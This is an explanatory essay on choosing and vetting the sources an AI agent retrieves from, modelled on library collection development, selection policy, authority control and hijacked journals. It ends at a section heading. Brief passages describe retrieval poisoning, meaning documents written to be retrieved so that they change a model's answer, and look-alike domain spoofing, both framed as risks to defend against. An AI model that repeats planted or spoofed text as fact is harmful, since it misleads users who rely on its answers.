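# Choosing the Sources an AI Agent May Retrieve From: Library Selection Methods and Their Limits

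## What is being selected, and why libraries are a useful comparison

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search. When a task depends on a fact that the model did not learn in training, or that may have changed since, the agent can look it up through retrieval, in which software fetches text from outside the model and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. The text may come from any public page that a search engine returns (open web search) or only from sources that someone approved beforehand. Approving sources in advance is close to what librarians call collection development, which means deciding what a library should hold, describing it so that readers can find it, and withdrawing it when it is no longer useful to them.

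### One question by two routes

When someone asks a question, retrieval software searches a store of documents, or the web, for relevant text. It copies the best-matching passages into the model's input, next to the question. The model then writes an answer from the question, the passages and whatever it retains from training. The passages don't change the model itself, so a new question can require a new search.

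The question of how much a carer can earn while claiming Carer's Allowance shows where people can intervene. Carer's Allowance is a British payment to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person and earn no more than a weekly limit. The government's page, *Carer's Allowance*, gives the limit as £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses. Which?'s consumer guide, *Carer's Allowance explained*, lists £151 for the 2024–25 tax year, £196 for 2025–26 and £204 for 2026–27. A carer earning £200 a week is therefore under the limit in December 2026 but would have been over it a year earlier.

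The agent can find the answer in a curated corpus, a stored set of approved documents that it searches instead of the web. GOV.UK Chat is a large working example, though it is a chatbot rather than a full agent. It went live in the British government's phone app on 14 May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Its builders made their main choices long before launch. They limited the service to guidance on GOV.UK, the central government website. This excludes even ons.gov.uk, the site of the national statistics office, according to the privacy notice, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*.

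The builders then filtered GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages down to about 100,000, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record that DSIT, the service's parent ministry, issued in October 2025. The filter selects by document type, mainly to keep out personal data. The builders relied on the departments that wrote the remaining pages instead of reading and approving each one. Software cuts the remaining pages into roughly 700,000 passages and turns each into a list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

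When the question arrives, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and set weights that rank current and relevant material higher. They also instructed the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, and to give a partial answer where the guidance does not cover the whole question. Users see links to the pages behind the answer and can check them. Approved text does not guarantee a correct answer. The service used only GOV.UK guidance, and its accuracy in testing rose from 76% to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the failures were answers to only part of the question.

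On the other route, nobody assembles a collection. The agent's builder switches on a search tool and leaves most of the rest to the model. In the version described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model decides whether the question needs a search, receives the results in its input, searches again if necessary and cites pages in its answer. The builder's main control is an allowlist, a list of approved sources that excludes all others. OpenAI's *Web search* allows up to 100 domains on such a list. The builder can also choose how much text from the results reaches the model and later inspect every address the model consulted. An organisation's administrator may have narrowed the list further or switched search off.

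Suppose the builder enters "gov.uk". Under the rule in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry covers all of a domain's subdomains, so this one would admit the official page, where the limit is £204. It would also admit a page at warwickshire.gov.uk from Warwickshire County Council (2025), where the limit is £196, and an older copy of *Carer's Allowance* at an hmrc.gov.uk address, where it is £151. An entry for www.gov.uk alone would exclude the second and third pages, along with everything else that councils publish.

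The council's page was correct when it appeared on 5 August 2025, but it is now a stale document, meaning a genuine document whose content was once right and no longer applies. A reader cannot tell this from the publication date alone and needs to know the validity period, the dates between which the content applies. For the £204 limit, that period began on 6 April 2026, according to a government circular, *ADM memo 05/26*. A reader who checks only a page's heading can also be misled. Without an allowlist, a search might return PocketWise's *Carers & Disability Benefits*, a page on an unvetted site that is headed 2026/27 but still has the £196 limit.

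### The library cycle and its counterparts

Librarians have divided this kind of work into stages, each of which has a counterpart for an agent. The Kentucky Department for Libraries and Archives' *Collection Development*, a state agency's guide for public libraries, covers policy, selection, purchase, cataloguing and weeding (removing items under stated criteria). University libraries often add another stage, a formal review. UW-Whitewater's *IX. Collection Evaluation* describes one in which staff analyse usage every year, treat requests for loans from other libraries as feedback and compare their holdings with standard lists.

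| Stage | In a library | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Staff write down whom the collection serves, what it covers and how they choose | A selection policy: the written purpose, scope and criteria for accepting or refusing sources |
| Selection | Staff judge candidates with the help of reviews, award lists and readers' requests | People approve or refuse a publisher, a domain, a section of a site or one document |
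| Cataloguing | Staff describe each item and link it to an authority record for its author | People record who publishes each source, at which addresses, and when its content applies; software enforces the decision |
| Use | Readers borrow, and ask for what they cannot find | The agent retrieves passages; logs show which sources it used and which questions it could not answer |
| Review | Staff compare the collection with readers' needs | People re-examine approved sources on a schedule |
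| Deselection | Staff withdraw misleading, superseded or irrelevant items | People take a source off the allowlist, or delete its passages from the corpus |

An authority record, the least familiar item in the table, establishes the identity of a person or organisation and links the variant names and addresses they appear under. In *Building Sustainable Collections of Free Third-Party Web Resources* (2001), the collections librarian Louis Pitschmann illustrated why the web needs something similar by pointing out that an essay on gravity by "I. Newton" might be the school project of a twelve-year-old called Ian Newton. The gov.uk case is the same problem with organisations, because a ministry and a county council share the end of an address and only a record of who publishes where can distinguish them.

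A library usually accepts a book as a whole, but a web selector has to choose the unit of approval, which is what a single decision covers. The selection row does not show this choice. The entry for "gov.uk" went wrong because its unit was too large.

In the use stage, the staff of a retrieval service can find gaps in its collection much as librarians do. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union from a curated corpus. When the corpus lacked the answer, the model declined to give one. A log of such refusals shows staff what the corpus lacks, as requests for outside loans do in a library. However, UBC Wiki's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG)*, an introduction for librarians, warns that models may answer when they should express uncertainty,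 and the log will miss any gap that the model fills from memory.

Review is the stage a builder can most easily leave out. Adding a domain to a list takes seconds, and nothing in the list requires anyone to look at the domain again. Static approval, in which someone approves a source once with no planned re-examination, follows the library cycle only as far as the fourth row.

### Why anyone has to choose

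The web is too large for a builder to check every source before deciding which to admit. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) counts 113.5 million passages from 1,035,806 domains in MS MARCO v2.1, a collection of web text used in search research. At ten minutes a domain, one reviewer would need about a hundred working years to review them all once. The 30 largest domains would take only five hours, but they supply just 16.89% of the passages. Coverage, the share of users' questions that the approved sources can answer, might be higher or lower than that, depending on what users ask. Either way, a reviewer soon runs out of large sources and has to choose which small ones to check.

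Space in the model's input is limited as well. Only the best-matching passages get in, so every source added to a collection competes with the ones already there. For example, Warwickshire's list of conditions for Carer's Allowance repeats the official list almost word for word, except for the earnings figure, which is outdated. A search that compares meanings has very little to distinguish the two pages by, so it may retrieve the outdated one instead of the current one, or retrieve both. For this question, the council's page adds an error and no correct answer that GOV.UK lacks. It would still be an obvious source to include for questions about the council's own support for carers.

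So a selector cannot judge a source's value from the source alone. Pitschmann compared each website in a collection to a piece of a mosaic, and argued that redundant pieces "will only encumber it". He noted that the old reason for buying duplicates does not apply to web pages, because any number of people can read the same page at once. Agreement between two sources can still be useful evidence, but only if each was researched independently, which is not the case when a council page restates GOV.UK.

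There is still a case for some overlap. Citizens Advice's *Carer's Allowance* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, is reviewing overpayments made between 2015 and 2025 because an investigation found its guidance on earnings unclear. A collection built only from the department's guidance would have had the same fault. An independent explanation of the rule might have exposed it, even if it covered the same material.

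### Where the comparison weakens

Pitschmann argued that free web resources are "fundamentally different" from scholarly print and need their own selection criteria. He had reviewed more than 50 subject gateways, the hand-picked catalogues of websites that libraries and universities in Britain and elsewhere were then building. One librarian he spoke to while preparing his report saw no such difference, saying that he selected only "quality sites" and that choosing them was the same as choosing good books.

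Pitschmann's argument rests mainly on what happens to a text before and after a librarian sees it. Editors, reviewers and a publisher have worked on a scholarly book before it reaches the library, and the publisher's name is itself evidence of its quality. He estimated that far fewer than one percent of web resources received a formal review, so the person who selects a website must do checking that others have already done for a book. He also granted that the intellectual content of web resources is "not inherently different" from that of other formats, and that much of the reasoning behind a library's collection policy carries over. The gap in vetting is smaller where an institution edits its own site, as government departments do on GOV.UK.

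The other half of the argument, about permanence, applies to well-run sites too. A library book keeps the text that the librarian judged, but a web page can change or disappear the day after someone approves it. The official Carer's Allowance page, for example, shows a different figure now than it did when the limit was £151, and users need that change. A builder can store a copy of a page, which protects the text from alteration but lets it go out of date. The Icelandic corpus consists of about 670 articles written between 2011 and 2013, and nobody has updated them since. The builder can instead follow the live page. GOV.UK Chat receives a new version each time a department publishes or changes a page, so it stays current, but it relies on text that nobody had seen at the time of approval.

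Some authors also write in order to be retrieved. Publishers have always courted librarians, but an author could not get a book onto the shelf by wording it to match a reader's question. On the web, getting a page retrieved this way takes little effort. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put a fabricated claim on a personal page and found AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day. A poisoned document is one written or altered so that it will be retrieved and change the model's answer. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 42 studies mainly about planting such documents and only 4 mainly about protecting the collection itself.

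A library reader and a model also see different parts of a source. Someone who takes a book from a shelf sees the cover, the publisher's name, the year and the worn binding, and may grow suspicious before reading a word. A result from Anthropic's search tool consists of an address, a title, the date of the last update and text. GOV.UK Chat sends the model each passage with a description of its page and the headings above it. A capable model may well notice an old date or an odd tone, but it cannot notice what the software has removed. Losing the page design can also help. Pitschmann warned that attractive graphics and slick navigation make people less likely to notice false claims, and a model that reads plain text sees neither the graphics nor the navigation.

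Libraries can also leave much of the judgement to their readers. The Kentucky guide calls for libraries to offer a broad range of viewpoints, and two books that disagree can both belong in a good collection because a reader can read both and judge between them. An agent with £196 and £204 in its input has to decide whether to choose one or report the conflict before the carer sees anything. The introduction for librarians at UBC describes a worse outcome, in which the model blends outdated and updated text into one misleading answer.

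## Writing the selection policy

Before approving any source, the people responsible for an agent should write down whom it serves and what those users ask, which sources are in scope, what standards those sources must meet, who decides, and how others can object. Librarians had long written such policies for books, and in the 1990s some began building subject gateways and needed policies for websites too. DESIRE, a European research project, drew up a long checklist that gateway staff could shorten to suit their own service.

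### Users and scope

The handbook that DESIRE published for gateway staff starts with the users and their information needs, then turns to aims that the service has the resources to meet. It defines a high-quality resource as "one that meets the information needs of the user", so staff have to know who will use a website before they can judge its quality. Pitschmann gave the example of a site on organ transplants that is outstanding for middle-school pupils but would be a low-quality source for university students.

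In an invented example, a charity is building an agent for unpaid carers in an English county called Midshire. People ring its helpline to ask whether they can claim Carer's Allowance, how much they can earn, and who could look after their mother for a weekend. Fifty such questions from the helpline's log describe the users better than a paragraph about "carers and their families", because a selector can test any proposed source against them.

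The policy next sets the scope, which is the first filter in DESIRE's *A list of quality selection criteria*. The scope questions mostly have yes-or-no answers. They cover which subjects to include, whether to accept commercial publishers or individual enthusiasts, and how to treat advertising, registration, other countries and other languages. Under "granularity", staff decide whether to select whole websites or single pages. Selectors reject anything out of scope without reading further. Pitschmann added that the policy should list any excluded source that users would expect to find, and give the reason. The Midshire charity might exclude carers' forums, for instance, because nobody checks the posts.

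DESIRE's handbook advises a new gateway to start narrow and broaden later. It also allows looser criteria for subjects with few resources and stricter ones for subjects with many. Varying the criteria this way suits the Midshire agent, which may find only one source on weekend care and dozens on the earnings limit.

### Criteria

When Pitschmann asked the librarian who chose only "quality sites" to define quality, the man gave no criteria. He may have chosen very well, but a colleague could not have taken over from him, and a publisher he turned down could not have known what to fix. Anyone reviewing his list five years later could not have told whether a site still belonged on it, because he never recorded why he had chosen it. The problem grows with the number of selectors, and some libraries have more than a hundred.

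DESIRE sorted its criteria into content (the information itself), form (its presentation), process (the people and systems that keep a site going) and collection management (what a source adds to those already available). Pitschmann's later synthesis of gateway policies includes many of the same criteria. The table lists his main criteria and shows how the work of applying them can be divided between software and people.

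| Criterion | What the selector wants to know | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where the source comes from | The domain and any public record of its owner | Whether the owner is the body that users would assume |
| Validity | Whether the content is well researched and is what it appears to be | Presence of references and contact details | Whether the references support the text, and why someone published it |
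| Accuracy | Whether the details are right | Spelling; figures that differ from a reference page | Which page to use as the reference |
| Authority | Whether the author and publisher have relevant expertise | A named author; the number of sites that link to the page | Whether the expertise fits this subject |
| Uniqueness | How much is original | Overlap with approved text | Whether a second explanation is worth having |
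| Completeness | Whether the promised content is there | Empty pages and "under construction" notices | Whether the gaps matter |
| Coverage | How deeply this one source treats its subject | Which sample questions bring up a passage | Whether the passage answers the question |
| Currency | Whether it reflects present rules and thinking | Dates on the page; changes since the last visit | Whether an undated or old page still applies |
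| Audience | Whom the author was writing for | Reading level | Whether it suits these users |
| Integrity | Whether the content, site and server will last | Dead links, downtime, update history | Whether the publisher has the means and the will to continue |

Pitschmann's "coverage" describes a single source, not the whole collection.

Some criteria matter more or less when the reader is an agent. Pitschmann called server stability "perhaps the single most important criterion", but an agent that searches stored copies can keep working even if a site's server is down for days. Page design mattered to human visitors, although SOSIG, a British social science gateway whose procedure DESIRE reprinted, told staff to rank content above form and rarely to reject a site on design alone. For an agent, form matters mainly because it affects whether software can extract the text intact. If a page shows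 its date only in an image, for example, the model may not receive the date.

A careless or dishonest publisher can produce almost every sign of quality in the software column. A page can have a recent date, a bibliography and perfect spelling and still be wrong. Pitschmann knew of an early form of this problem. A university's web address suggested expertise, but a tilde in the address usually meant a personal page that the university only hosted.

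AI models can now do part of the work in the last column, but the evidence on how they judge credibility calls for care. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared credibility ratings by three models, including GPT-4o mini, with those of expert services such as NewsGuard, and found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language. Those models are old, and a current one can open a page, list every figure and compare each with an official source. But someone still has to tell it which source is official, and anyone who can imitate credible-sounding wording can raise a rating that depends on it.

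### One source on one page

Suppose a helpline worker proposes the website of the Midshire Carers' Centre, which is also invented. The site has separate sections on local support and benefits. A selector might complete the form like this.

| Question | Evidence to record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit of approval? | Exact addresses | Two sections, judged separately: local support (34 pages) and benefits (9 pages) |
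| Is it in scope? | The line of the scope statement that applies | Yes, both: registered charity; carers' services and benefits |
| Which users' questions does it answer? | Sample questions, each with the passage that answers it | Local support: 11 of 14. Benefits: 6 of 6, one wrongly |
| Who publishes it? | An outside record with the same web address | The charity register matches |
| Who wrote it? | Name or team, and relevant experience | Local support: staff who run the services. Benefits: no author |
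| Is it accurate? | Five facts checked outside the site | Local support: five correct, by telephone. Benefits: four correct; earnings limit given as £196, against £204 on GOV.UK |
| What does it add? | Comparison with approved sources | Local support: nothing else lists these services. Benefits: restates GOV.UK |
| When does it apply? | Validity period, as well as the update date | Local support: timetable runs to 31 March 2027. Benefits: 2025–26 rates |
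| Who maintains it? | Update history and a contact who corrects errors | Local support: monthly updates, named editor. Benefits: last changed in May 2025 |
| Does the publisher gain from the answer? | Funding and advertising | The council pays for some services; acceptable for listings, not for comparing providers |
| **Decision** | Reasons, name, date, next review | **Approve local support; refuse benefits as outdated and duplicate.** Selector's name, 5 December 2026; review by 31 March 2027 |

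Adding up scores would have led to a worse decision. The benefits section would score well because it covers every sample question on its subject and comes from a reputable charity, but an agent relying on it would wrongly tell a carer earning £200 a week that they could not claim. Approving the whole domain would also have included this section.

The recorded reasons matter if the centre corrects the figure and applies again, because duplication would then be the only ground for refusal, and a weaker one. If the centre's advisers had also explained a rule that the official guidance leaves unclear, the selector might well accept the section.

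### Selection or censorship

A policy for refusing sources is open to the charge of censorship. Lester Asheim defended librarians against that charge in *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), but he began by conceding most of it. A reader went without James Joyce's *Ulysses* whether customs officers had barred it, a pressure group had forced it off the shelves or the librarian had chosen not to buy it. Asheim argued that librarians could not defend themselves by saying they controlled only their own shelves, because in many towns the library was the only real source of books. Lack of money and space was not a sufficient defence either, since librarians would refuse some books even with unlimited funds. Even the profession's standards, such as the author's sincerity or a book's likely effect on readers, were vague enough for a censor to use.

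Asheim thought selectors and censors differ in how they apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, so he judges the whole work and weighs what it contains. He also trusts readers to think for themselves. A censor looks for reasons to reject the book, so he picks out passages and may turn to the author's politics or private life. Asheim counted it as censorship when a librarian rejected a book to avoid a complaint nobody had yet made.

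Parts of this approach suit an agent poorly. Keeping a book if anything in it is good makes sense when the reader can see the bad pages and discount them. Most of the carers' centre's benefits section is good, but a user who asks about earnings may see only the wrong figure. A selector can keep Asheim's generous attitude by looking for the parts of a site worth saving, while judging each part strictly.

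His rule against judging authors is also harder to follow on the web, where DESIRE's checks include an author's education, occupation and earlier publications. A selector can follow both by using only facts about the author that bear on the text. For a benefits page, for example, the selector could consider the author's training as a benefits adviser but not the author's politics.

Motive is the weak point because nobody can observe it. Asheim accepted that people falsely claim good motives and that others have to check their words against their actions. A written procedure makes that check possible. In *Case v. Unified School District No. 233* (1995), a federal court in Kansas considered school officials' removal of the novel *Annie on My Mind* from their libraries. A model policy from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2023) quotes the court's finding that the officials' disregard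 of established procedure was "important evidence of their improper motivation".

### Who decides, and who can object

The policy should name the person who approves sources and the body that person answers to. MCDL, an Ohio county library, makes its executive director responsible for selection within policies that the board sets (*Collection Materials and Selection*, 2018, revised June 2026). Any resident of the library's area can ask in writing for a review of an item.

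The American Library Association (ALA) calls such a review reconsideration. Under ALA's *Statement of Policy*, no single employee may remove an item, and people who want to keep it have the same right of appeal as people who want it removed. Under ALA's *Formal Reconsideration*, updated in November 2026, staff acknowledge the request, explain the timetable, and record the objector's reasons and whether the objector examined the whole item. Reviewers then examine the whole item themselves, judge it against the selection criteria, and send a written decision that explains any right of appeal and its deadline.

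ALA's *Reconsideration Committees* adds that the committee should have an odd number of members, that its report should include minority opinions, and that the item should stay available during the review. ALA's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* includes a question about what the resource does well and promises the objector a written reply within 30 days.

To limit abuse by people who file objections to long lists of titles they found online, ALA also suggests allowing one item per form, capping how many items a person can challenge at a time, and setting a period during which a decision stands. Under SSPL's *Guidelines and procedures for reconsideration of library materials*, staff at the public library consider a repeat request only if its grounds are substantially different. Whoever manages an agent's sources would need similar limits, especially for publishers, who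 have a commercial reason to keep applying.

The rule that challenged material stays available during review needs changing for an agent. Leaving a disputed novel on the shelf for a month does little harm, but an agent could repeat a wrong earnings limit to thousands of people in that time. The policy could let one person suspend a source immediately for a factual error or suspected tampering, with the source returning automatically if it isn't fully reviewed within, say, two weeks. Complaints about a source's viewpoint would take the slower route, with the source still in use, so that emergency suspension doesn't become an easy way to censor.

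### The power of whoever keeps the list

Even with these safeguards, a list gives its keeper a great deal of editorial power. Library readers can browse the shelves, notice what is missing and go elsewhere, but an agent's users see a finished answer, which may not reveal that the keeper left out every critic of a government department or every competitor of a sponsor. A keeper could make such omissions without malice, simply to avoid trouble. Asheim's point about the town with one library applies even more strongly to an agent that many people use as their only source.

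Without a list of approved sources, an agent searching the open web depends on a search company's ranking, which users cannot inspect. Libraries have faced a similar problem when they let suppliers select titles for them. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Understanding the Governance Challenges of Public Libraries Subscribing to Digital Content Distributors*, interviewed 15 American librarians whose libraries subscribed to ready-made digital collections. The librarians had little idea why the suppliers included particular titles, and they could usually act only after a bad one had appeared. In January 2023, a search for "covid-19" on one such service, Hoopla, returned e-books of misinformation and conspiracy theories among the top results. It is therefore useful to compare those who might select an agent's sources by whether users can hold them to account.

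The easiest remedy is to publish the policy and the reasons for each refusal, so that outsiders can see whether the keeper treats similar sources alike. The drawback is that manipulators can also read the criteria, and will supply the named author and recent date that the criteria require. Choosing criteria that are hard to fake, such as a match with an outside register, is a better response to this risk than keeping the policy secret.

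An appeal helps people who know about a refusal and care enough to contest it, and they are more often publishers than users. It also does little good if the person who keeps the source list is the only one who hears it. Libraries can send an appeal to a board. A company that runs an agent would have to create an equivalent, with members who did not make the original decision.

Letting users set their own limits on sources spreads power more directly. A carer could limit the agent to official guidance, add charities, or let it search the open web with a warning. ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* similarly recommends letting users opt out of AI products where possible and keeping ordinary, non-personalised ways of searching available alongside them. But most people are likely to leave the default unchanged, and some of those who change it will pick sources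 that match their views.

Disclosing sources, as GOV.UK Chat does with the links under its answers, lets users check what the agent used but not what the keeper excluded. A short statement of scope beside the answer, such as "This service searches government and registered charity pages only", would help users see what was left out, as would a public list of refused sources. ALA's guidance also recommends scheduled reviews of AI-assisted search for patterns that make particular viewpoints or communities less visible, because a user could not detect these patterns from a single answer.

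Together these measures let people see and challenge the keeper's choices, but the keeper still makes them. That is tolerable for a benefits helpline whose users can also phone an adviser or search the web. It is much less tolerable where the agent is the only practical way to get information.

### Material that AI wrote

*Books by Bots* (American Libraries, September 2025) reported that collection policies on AI were hard to find, although AI-generated books were already reaching libraries. A librarian in Virginia had ordered a children's book that claimed rabbits "can even make their own clothes". Its publisher had nearly 500 titles, no website and no named authors.

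Libraries with such clauses disagree about what to do. *Generative AI and Collection Development Policies*, by Jacobs, Huggard and Wegner, collects several examples. Jasper-Dubois County Public Library refuses books that are "primarily generated" by AI. Richmond Hill Public Library in Canada will not reject a work for that reason alone, but tries to label it in the catalogue. Waterloo Public Library makes "reasonable efforts" not to buy AI-generated content, labels any it acquires anyway, and removes it only on the same grounds as any other item. It accepts work that a person wrote and then edited with AI.

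Jacobs and her colleagues at Salt Lake County Library proposed admitting AI material that meets the usual criteria, with extra scrutiny of its accuracy. Some staff wanted a total ban and others wanted no special rules, and the team had to cancel a training session after complaints about its content and tone. At Lower Merion in Pennsylvania, a committee met about eight times between September 2025 and April 2026, according to Bibliotheca's *AI Policy in Libraries* (2026), and the library also settled on "reasonable efforts".

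American Libraries' *Council II* (2026) reported that ALA's governing council approved its guidance on 28 June 2026. Under the guidance, libraries should address "known or reasonably identifiable" AI material and may legitimately decide not to buy it.

The cautious wording reflects how little a selector can detect. A clause works best when someone has disclosed the use of AI. American copyright records sometimes include this information, and one entry for a thriller gives the share of original human writing as 60% to 80%. Most web pages have no such record. Without disclosure, selectors look for signs of AI such as an author with no history, an implausible number of titles, repetitive prose or a hand with six fingers. Checking for these signs catches careless publishers but also casts suspicion on human authors. Staff at Salt Lake County wondered whether AI had been used in a picture book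 with awkward wording and odd perspective, then found a real author with a photograph, a biography and active social media, and no indication of AI.

Selectors cannot depend on closer reading to identify machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not reliably tell machine-written text from human writing, even when a small model had produced it. People who reported expertise in the field judged more accurately, so trained selectors may do somewhat better. Detection software can add clues, but IFLS, a Wisconsin library system, warns its members in *AI in Library Collections* that such software is not always accurate. These limits matter for a selection policy because, as library technology consultant Nick Tanzi told American Libraries, "The worst policy is policy you can't enforce".

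For an agent, it makes more sense to base the clause on facts that a selector can establish. Much bad AI text can be rejected on ordinary quality grounds anyway. In a Capital News Service story that Bridge Michigan republished, the interim director of East Lansing's library said that the AI books her staff had seen were poor enough to reject regardless of who wrote them. Fluent text with a wrong figure is more dangerous, and only a check against an outside record will find the error, whether a person or a machine made it. A ban would also exclude a council page that AI drafted and an officer then checked line by line. The Midshire charity might therefore write: "We accept AI-generated text if a named publisher takes responsibility for it and it passes our accuracy checks. We do not count it as independent confirmation of a source that it restates."

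## Identifying a source and turning approval into an enforced rule

The Midshire charity has approved one section of a website and refused another. Software can apply that decision only through web addresses, so someone has to establish which addresses belong to the carers' centre and then choose a way to restrict the agent to them. Librarians identify authors and organisations through authority control, which means keeping one record for each and using it consistently. They have had less need for enforcement, because readers can't take a book from the shelves if the library never bought it.

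### How authority control works

A cataloguer who receives a new book looks up its author in an authority file. If the author has a record, the cataloguer uses the form of the name given there, whatever the title page says. If not, the cataloguer creates a record and notes the evidence for it. Many libraries share the file of names that the Library of Congress keeps. Its record for Mark Twain includes these parts:

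| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred form | Twain, Mark, 1835–1910 |
| Stable identifier | n 79021164 |
| Variant names | Forms from other languages and scripts, such as Make Tuwen, from Chinese |
| Related records | Clemens, Samuel Langhorne, 1835–1910 (his real name) |
| Evidence | Notes of where cataloguers found the names |

The identifier stays the same even if cataloguers revise the preferred form of a name. The dates after Mark Twain's name distinguish him from anyone else called that. National libraries prefer different forms, so the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF) groups their records for the same person under another number. When an organisation changes its name, cataloguers usually open a new record and link it to the old one. For example, a record for the Department for Work and Pensions would link to one for the Department of Social Security, which ran British benefits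 until 2001.

A model can draft much of this slow work, but someone has to check the drafts against the file. Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, describe a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT suggested Library of Congress subject headings for 30 theses. Only about half of the headings were both valid and specific enough. ChatGPT has improved since, but the remedy Tang and Jiang propose doesn't depend on the model's quality. Software looks up each suggestion in the Library's own data, and a cataloguer makes the final choice. The same approach suits records of web publishers. For example, a model can suggest a charity's registration number, and software can look it up in the register.

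### A record for a web publisher

A web publisher's record needs everything in Twain's record, plus the addresses the publisher controls and the people responsible for the text. The record for the invented carers' centre might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred name | Midshire Carers' Centre |
| Legal body and identifier | Registered charity, with its charity number |
| Variant names | Midshire Carers; MCC |
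| Domains held | midshirecarers.example; an older address, mcc.example, redirects to it |
| Related bodies | Midshire County Council pays for some services but does not edit the site |
| Sections | /support (approved); /benefits (refused) |
| Responsible editor | Local support: named editor. Benefits: nobody named |
| Evidence of ownership | The charity register gives the same main address; the centre confirmed both addresses by telephone, on a number from the register |
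| Date checked | 5 December 2026 |

Evidence of who runs a site has to come from outside the site. Anyone can copy a charity number onto a web page, but it is much harder for an impostor to change the web address in the charity's entry on the register. The selector should also take the telephone number from the register, since a false site can list a false number. For a very important publisher, the selector can also choose a code and ask the person on the telephone to put it on the site. If the code appears, it shows that this person controls the domain, which is useful only if the selector already knows who the person is.

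Attaching the approval to the charity number instead of the domain lets the selector keep the same record when a domain changes. If the centre moves to a new domain, the selector checks it and adds it to the record, which still holds the reasons for the original decision. If someone else takes over the old domain, the selector can remove it and keep the rest of the record.

### Hijacked journals

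Academic publishing has the best-documented cases of domain names failing to prove identity. A hijacked journal is a website that impersonates a real scholarly journal, usually to collect fees from authors. Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board* describes how hijackers copy the real journal's title and its ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical. Hijackers have mostly chosen niche and university journals. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that several of these journals existed only in print, so a suspicious reader would have had no official website to compare with the fake.

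Some of these sites got into Scopus, Elsevier's large database of scholarly literature, which researchers treat as a list of approved sources. Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, found at least 67 that had entered the database since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus had indexed unauthorised articles, in 23 the homepage link in the real journal's profile was compromised, and in 11 both had happened. In 2020, Scopus indexed nearly 500 articles from a clone of the journal *Talent Development and Excellence*. It removed them only after the real publisher complained.

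Scopus covers more than 27,000 active peer-reviewed journals, according to The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024), so 67 cases in a decade is a very low rate. But being listed in Scopus gave the false sites credibility. A builder who made an allowlist by copying homepage links from Scopus could have approved some of the 34 clones whose addresses appeared there under the names of real journals. Scopus deleted all its links to journal homepages in December 2023, according to Abalkina, quoted in Seadle's *hijackers target scopus*.

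Being in the index also makes a clone valuable. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that some hijacked journals with articles in Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months. An agent that millions of people consult would give impostors a similar reason to get onto its list.

Enago's *Attention Scopus Users! Study Reveals 67 Hijacked Journals Prompting Concerns* describes two ways that hijackers took over journals' Scopus listings. They renewed a journal's internet address before its owner did, or got Scopus to list a false address that redirected to their site. A selector who opens the listed address and sees a plausible journal will miss both.

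Several registers can help, though each confirms only part of an identity:

- **Charity and company registers** confirm that a legal body exists. Britain's company register does not list websites, so a company's domain needs other evidence.
- **The Research Organization Registry (ROR)** covers universities, institutes and funders. Its records resemble library authority records, with an identifier, variant names, related organisations and a website.
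- **The ISSN register** shows which title a number belongs to. The number alone proves nothing about a site that displays it.
- **Domain registration data** gives the date someone registered the domain, but often hides the owner's name. A recent date is suspicious for a journal founded in 1970.
- **The Hijacked Journal Checker**, which Retraction Watch publishes, lists known clones and has 400 entries. A journal's absence from it shows only that nobody has reported a clone yet.

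A domain's ending is stronger evidence of who runs a site when someone controls who may use that ending. Only public bodies can have a name ending in gov.uk, for example, although the ending doesn't show whether the body is a ministry or a county council. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that replacing a Latin "a" in a familiar name with a Cyrillic "а" can produce a different domain that looks identical on screen. Selectors should therefore copy addresses from a register, not from an email or an application form, and have software reject unexpected characters.

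### How much to approve at once

Even when the publisher of a site is known, there is still a choice between approving the whole site and approving only parts of it. Approving or rejecting all of the Icelandic news portal Vísir, for example, would be a mistake. Einarsson and colleagues had reviewers flag unsuitable sources in answers that an AI system had built from open web search. The reviewers flagged Vísir eight times, although it is a mainstream outlet that 61% of the Icelandic public rate as politically independent. Some flags were for off-topic articles. All the flags for untrustworthiness were for opinion pieces contributed by members of the public, which Vísir publishes in a section clearly separate from its news.

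Someone who looked only at the number of flags might drop Vísir and lose a major news source, while someone who relied only on its reputation might approve the whole domain and admit opinion pieces from anyone who submits one. There are only eight flags, and most flags in the study rested on one reviewer's judgement, so they cannot show that the newsroom is always reliable. But they are consistent with the site's own description of how different people produce its news and opinion articles under different rules.

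That suggests choosing as the unit of approval the largest part of a site that the same people check in the same way. For a small charity with one careful editor, this may be the whole domain. For Vísir it is the news section, and for the Midshire centre it is the local support section. Approving a whole publisher is riskier because the approval would extend to any sites it starts later. Approving single documents gives the most control but suits text that rarely changes. The centre updates its 34 support pages every month, and a list of individual pages would leave out each new one until someone noticed.

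Approving a section of a site is only useful if software can recognise that section. The Midshire centre puts its support pages under /support, so a rule can name that path. Many news sites use the same address format for reports and opinion pieces, so a rule based on addresses cannot separate them. The builder would have to collect the pages and sort them by section label, or leave the site out.

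### Four ways to enforce the list

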